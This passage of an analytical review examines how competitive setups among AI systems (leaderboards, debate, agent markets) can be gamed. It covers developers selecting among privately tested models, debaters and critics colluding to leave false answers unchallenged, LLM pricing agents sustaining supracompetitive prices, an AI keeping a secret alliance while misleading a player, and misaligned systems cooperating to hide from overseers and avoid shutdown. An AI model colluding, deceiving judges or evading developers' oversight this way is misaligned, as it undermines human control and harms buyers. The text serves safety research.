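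Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. To see how much a developer could gain from such testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and disclosed this.

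Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps the best of several scores is exploiting ordinary noise. Arena had a stronger objection to a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. That gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 51.6%. It added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

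New votes remove the luck from a model's score, but the developer still gains from having picked the version that voters like most. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, though that depends on how well votes measure quality.

The operators have since changed some rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that offers early access must confirm that the tested model is the one it will release. But developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for rules that ban withdrawing scores and strictly limit the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time.

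### Style and substance

The Llama 4 release showed how a developer can tailor a model to voters. The version that reached second place on LMArena differed from the one Meta released to the public. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the ranked version gave longer, more engaging answers and used emojis that the public version lacked. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The episode suggests that style won votes, but we can't tell how many, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

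A leaderboard can estimate the effect of style by including it in the Bradley-Terry calculation. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but A's are always longer, and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A would then appear to lead B by about 70 points. With a term for the difference in length, the leaderboard can estimate the effect of length from votes across many models and subtract it from A's lead. Arena's researchers made such a correction in 2024 and found that length mattered more than formatting. GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

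The correction can penalize length too much if longer answers are better because they are more thorough. It also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. Adjusting for the number of words and bullet points, for example, doesn't stop an answer from winning by stating a falsehood confidently.

### Letting rivals reply

In a debate, an opponent can expose a lie to the judge. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* could not do this because they wrote their messages without answering each other's, and models on Arena cannot because they do not comment on each other's answers. A model in either contest can only beat a lying rival by pleasing the audience more, which it might do by telling a bigger lie.

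The sellers in Tang and colleagues' market could read each other's claims, but each had output only from its own tool and could not tell which rival claims were false. Even a seller that knew would have had little reason to expose a rival. Suppose one of ten sellers is exposed and loses all 36 of its customers. If they spread evenly over the other nine sellers, the one that exposed it gains only four. If there were only two sellers in the market, it would gain all 36.

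A right of reply could therefore work best when there are only two rivals, both can see the evidence, and the audience can check what they say. False accusations would also have to be penalized, or replies would become another means of sabotage, as they did when DeepMind's critic invented errors.

Experiments on debate are somewhat encouraging. The judge became more accurate in the training run by Arnesen and colleagues. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, even when they held strong prior beliefs. A reply could also be short, because the critic's first message accounted for all the benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured. But in Arnesen's debates one side always defended the right answer, whereas two sellers may both exaggerate.

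No published experiment appears to add a right of reply to a contest for buyers, votes or leaderboard places. The sales task in *Moloch's Bargain* would be easy to adapt. Each model could read both product descriptions and answer the other's pitch once, and researchers could count false accusations as well as false claims.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives buyers a reason to check sellers' claims. Sellers can back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer collects by proving the claim false. Suppose a seller charges $10 for a poor product that cost $4, advertises it as a good one and deposits $8. The seller makes $6 if nobody objects and loses $2 if the buyer challenges the claim. If a challenge costs $1, the buyer gains $7 by making one. Simulated sellers exploited a system based on ratings alone, but deceived buyers less when deposits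 were available.

Yang and colleagues lowered a merchant's reputation only when complaints exceeded the number an honest seller would receive by mistake. Merchants fabricated much less once lying reduced their sales, though they needed a prompt to reconsider their behaviour after their reputation fell. Both remedies rely on buyers discovering the truth after the purchase, but someone who votes for a wrong answer on a leaderboard may never discover that it was wrong.

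## When the competitors cooperate

Any safeguard that relies on a rival fails if the rival prefers to cooperate. Two sellers who could expose each other's false claims might both stay quiet, and two debaters might both leave a false answer unchallenged. The usual reply is that zero-sum rewards make such arrangements pointless, which is true if both competitors care only about those rewards.

### Why two rivals have nothing to share

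Suppose the two debaters in Irving and colleagues' zero-sum game expect rewards of v and −v. A joint plan that benefits both would have to give one more than v and the other more than −v. Those rewards would add up to more than zero, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Tossing a coin to decide who loses, or taking turns, doesn't help, because the average rewards also add up to zero.

But competitors may care about things that the contest does not reward. The British fruit pickers shared a fixed sum of money and still gained together by slowing down, because picking was tiring. The same can happen in a debate. Suppose each debater can check its rival's argument or skip the check. A debater that checks while its rival doesn't wins 2 points from the rival, and checking takes 1 point's worth of effort.

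| | Contest rewards of A and B | Rewards after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |
| Only A checks | 2 and −2 | 1 and −2 |
| Only B checks | −2 and 2 | −2 and 1 |
| Neither checks | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the cost included, both debaters prefer the last row to the first, although the judge would learn less. A penalty on argument length has the same effect, because both debaters lose less reward when both write less.

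In a single debate the arrangement is unstable, since each debater does better by checking whatever the other does. Repetition can stabilise it. Suppose each debater skips the check until the other breaks the arrangement, and then checks in every later round. Let c be the cost of checking, and let δ be the weight a debater gives to each round relative to the one before. Breaking the arrangement gains 2 − c once and loses c in every later round, so the arrangement holds if

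δ ≥ 1 − c/2

If c is 1, a debater will keep to the arrangement only if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If c is 0.1, it must value the next round at least 95% as much, and if c is zero, no debater that discounts the future at all will keep to the arrangement. A designer can also raise this threshold by increasing the reward for a lone checker. If that reward were 20 points instead of 2, the threshold would be 95% even when c is 1.

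A goal that both systems share can do more damage than a cost. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser −1, but acceptance of a certain false answer is also worth g to each debater. They could toss a coin to decide which of them argues badly. Each would then expect g on average, compared with zero from an honest contest, so any positive g gives them a motive to collude. But the debater chosen to lose gets −1 + g, and could get 1 by exposing the false answer. In a single debate, it therefore sticks to the agreement only if g is greater than 2.

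### Coalitions

With three or more competitors, some can gain together even if they care only about the contest. Suppose three contestants mark each other's work out of 10. Each one's score is the average of the two marks it receives, and its reward is its score minus the average of the other two scores. If everyone gives honest marks of 6, all three rewards are zero. If A and B instead give each other 10 and give C 2, while C stays honest, A and B each score 8 and get a reward of 3, while C scores 2 and gets −6.

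The rewards still add up to zero because C loses what A and B gain. A could do even better by betraying B. If A gives B a mark of 0 instead of 10, A's reward rises to 5.5 and B's falls to −2. Coalitions in zero-sum contests therefore tend to be temporary. *A Game of Bots*, a blog post about a game in which language models vote each other out, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet keeping a secret alliance while misleading another player to influence its vote.

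Hudson's joint scoring rule leaves less room for coalitions if all the predictors have the same information. An honest outsider then has the best possible expected score for whichever action the principal takes, so its expected relative reward cannot be negative. The coalition's total expected reward therefore cannot be positive. In the marking example, by contrast, C had no such protection, because A and B could lower its score directly.

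### Sellers who keep prices high

Price competition isn't zero-sum between sellers, because higher prices can raise all their profits at the buyers' expense. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each pay 1 to make a unit of a product. If each sets the best price for itself in a single round, they all charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08. If they all charge 2.05, as a monopolist owning the four firms would, each earns 0.20. A seller that then cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, while its rivals' profits fall to 0.08 each. Two debaters who have stopped checking each other face a similar temptation to break ranks.

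Economists first studied this with simple learning algorithms. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that two sellers using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts. According to Lee's review, researchers still dispute whether such results show coordination or only that the algorithms have not tried enough alternatives. There is also evidence from the German petrol market, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

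Even algorithms that pursue long-run reward often settle on competitive prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was an algorithm that assumes rarely tried prices may earn more than they have so far, which kept prices near the maximum when paired with itself.

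Language models reach high prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its competitor was a computer, and the agents could not communicate. Their prices still settled well above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was one cause.

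More capable models still set prices above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Theory suggests that buyers should benefit when sellers are impatient. In the model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. But telling a language model to be impatient may not make it impatient. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans.

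The level of collusion depends heavily on the model. Lee ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning set to the minimum. All-Claude markets captured 79% of the possible increase in profit from the competitive to the monopoly level, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the level a monopolist would choose. Mixing models did not generally lower collusion, and only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini sellers tended to lead prices upward, while DeepSeek sellers priced slightly lower and collected more of the profit.

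Prices also depend on what the sellers can see. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using language models in the market where the cheapest seller wins. In one, each agent read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round, and buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other, each agent saw a summary of its own results and revised its pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, and buyers kept 95%. The researchers ran further tests in a market with differentiated products and traced most of the difference to what the agents could see. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the sellers' prices and the competitive price, and so did summarising the history.

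Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has specific legal implications, and nobody in these markets made an agreement. The experiments are still a warning to designers of other contests that language models can find mutual gains without communicating when the rewards leave room for them. The experiments don't show that models would cooperate in a contest where mutual gain is impossible.

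### Playing against a copy

Self-play raises a further difficulty because the two competitors are the same model and may expect to make the same choice. In the earlier example of two debaters deciding whether to check, a debater that treats its copy's choice as fixed will check, since checking is better by 1 point whatever the copy does. A debater that reasons "whatever I choose, my copy will choose too" compares only the first and last rows of the table, and finds skipping the check better because it scores 0 rather than −1.

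The copies don't have to be exactly alike. If a debater thinks its copy will match its choice with probability p, it expects 1 − 2p from checking and 2p − 2 from skipping. Skipping looks better when p is above 75%.

These two ways of reasoning correspond to rival theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory compares actions by their effects, and a debater's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Evidential decision theory compares actions by what to expect given that the agent takes them, so it takes into account that the copy can be expected to make the same choice.

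The joint scoring rule depends on this distinction. A predictor facing an exact copy gets its own score minus an identical score, which is zero whatever they report. If it reasons that both reports will change together, the reward gives it no reason to be honest, and any slight preference for less work or for a particular outcome can decide what it reports. Hudson therefore appeals to causal decision theory, under which a predictor regards only its own report as under its control and tries to beat the copy. Hudson acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model adopts this theory and keeps following it.

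The training algorithm in Hudson's experiments treated the copy's predictions as fixed, so it rewarded the behaviour that causal decision theory recommends. A more capable model might still reason differently about its copy in a new situation. Giving the copies different roles may help, because a solver and a critic face different choices, but each could still work out what the other would do in its place.

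Separate systems might also cooperate because they expect to reason alike. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would independently arrive at the same best methods of reasoning. Each could then predict the others from its own conclusions, so they could cooperate without communicating, even with different goals. This argument is about systems far better at reasoning than people, and it depends on how far their methods would converge.

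### Whether training removes collusion

The case for optimism is that training works against collusion at every step. Suppose neither debater checks. If one happens to check during training, it earns 1 instead of 0, and the algorithm makes checking more likely. Its partner then loses 2 points, so it has an incentive to check too. DeepMind's debate experiment, in which the critic learned to stop conceding, fits this account. But the critic's concessions were not planned collusion, so the experiment shows only that training can remove an ordinary habit of agreement.

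The argument holds only if the algorithm credits each side with its own reward alone, as Self-RedTeam does. In the table, the combined reward is highest when neither debater checks, so a network credited with both rewards would learn to collude.

Training also can't reward a system for exposing its competitor until the system does so. Systems that understand how training works and want to protect a shared goal could therefore deliberately avoid exposing each other. Weak systems are unlikely to manage this for long, since chance variation in their behaviour would occasionally produce a betrayal, but a more capable system might control its behaviour better.

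Systems with different goals can still form such a pact, because zero-sum rewards do not make their underlying goals opposed. Suppose two systems each want control of the same resource, worth 1 to whichever gets it, and their developers will shut both down if either exposes the other. Each system can expect 0.5 if they cooperate and later toss a coin for the resource, but 0 if either exposes the other, so both have reason to avoid shutdown even though they are rivals.

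Kenton and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that systems that are already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They propose starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and training them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". On this view, debate training can keep a model from drifting into collusion, but it doesn't fix a model that already prefers a shared goal to winning.

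The two sides therefore disagree more about what the players want when the game begins than about the game itself. A model that cares mainly about reward, as the late version of o3 seemed to, would have good reason to betray its partner for a win. That makes it unlikely to collude in this setting, though dangerous in others. A direct test would train debaters to share a hidden goal, then measure how much reward for winning it takes to make them expose each other.

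### Diverse systems in competing roles

Another approach is to choose competitors that would find it hard to cooperate. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that developers could get trustworthy answers from a group of highly capable systems without trusting any one of them. He argues that collusion is harder when there are many systems with different histories and objectives, when they have limited contact, and when each makes a single decision instead of meeting the others repeatedly and observing their actions. It is harder still if one defector can ruin the plan, as when any of several critics can expose a false answer.

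If each of 20 critics independently keeps quiet about a false answer 90% of the time, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only about 12%. But if all 20 are copies, or reason so similarly that they always make the same choice, the chance remains 90%. Drexler's case therefore depends more on real differences between the systems than on their number.

The pricing experiments partly support this. Bichler and colleagues found that a single uncooperative rival could bring down a high price. A learning algorithm that stayed slightly below a language model's price took 71% of the profit, and after about 200 rounds the model stopped keeping its price high and both prices fell. Yet in single runs, three language-model sellers of the same kind kept prices well above the competitive level, and four held them at the maximum. Lee's mixed markets show that using models from different developers does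 not always keep prices down either. However, the sellers in these experiments don't have the competing roles Drexler recommends, because none of them earns anything by exposing another.

A debate between two copies of one model has competing roles but few of his other safeguards. It involves only two systems, they share a history, and each sees everything the other says to the judge. Adding critics from different developers would make collusion harder but would give up the equal knowledge that self-play provides and Hudson's scoring rule requires.
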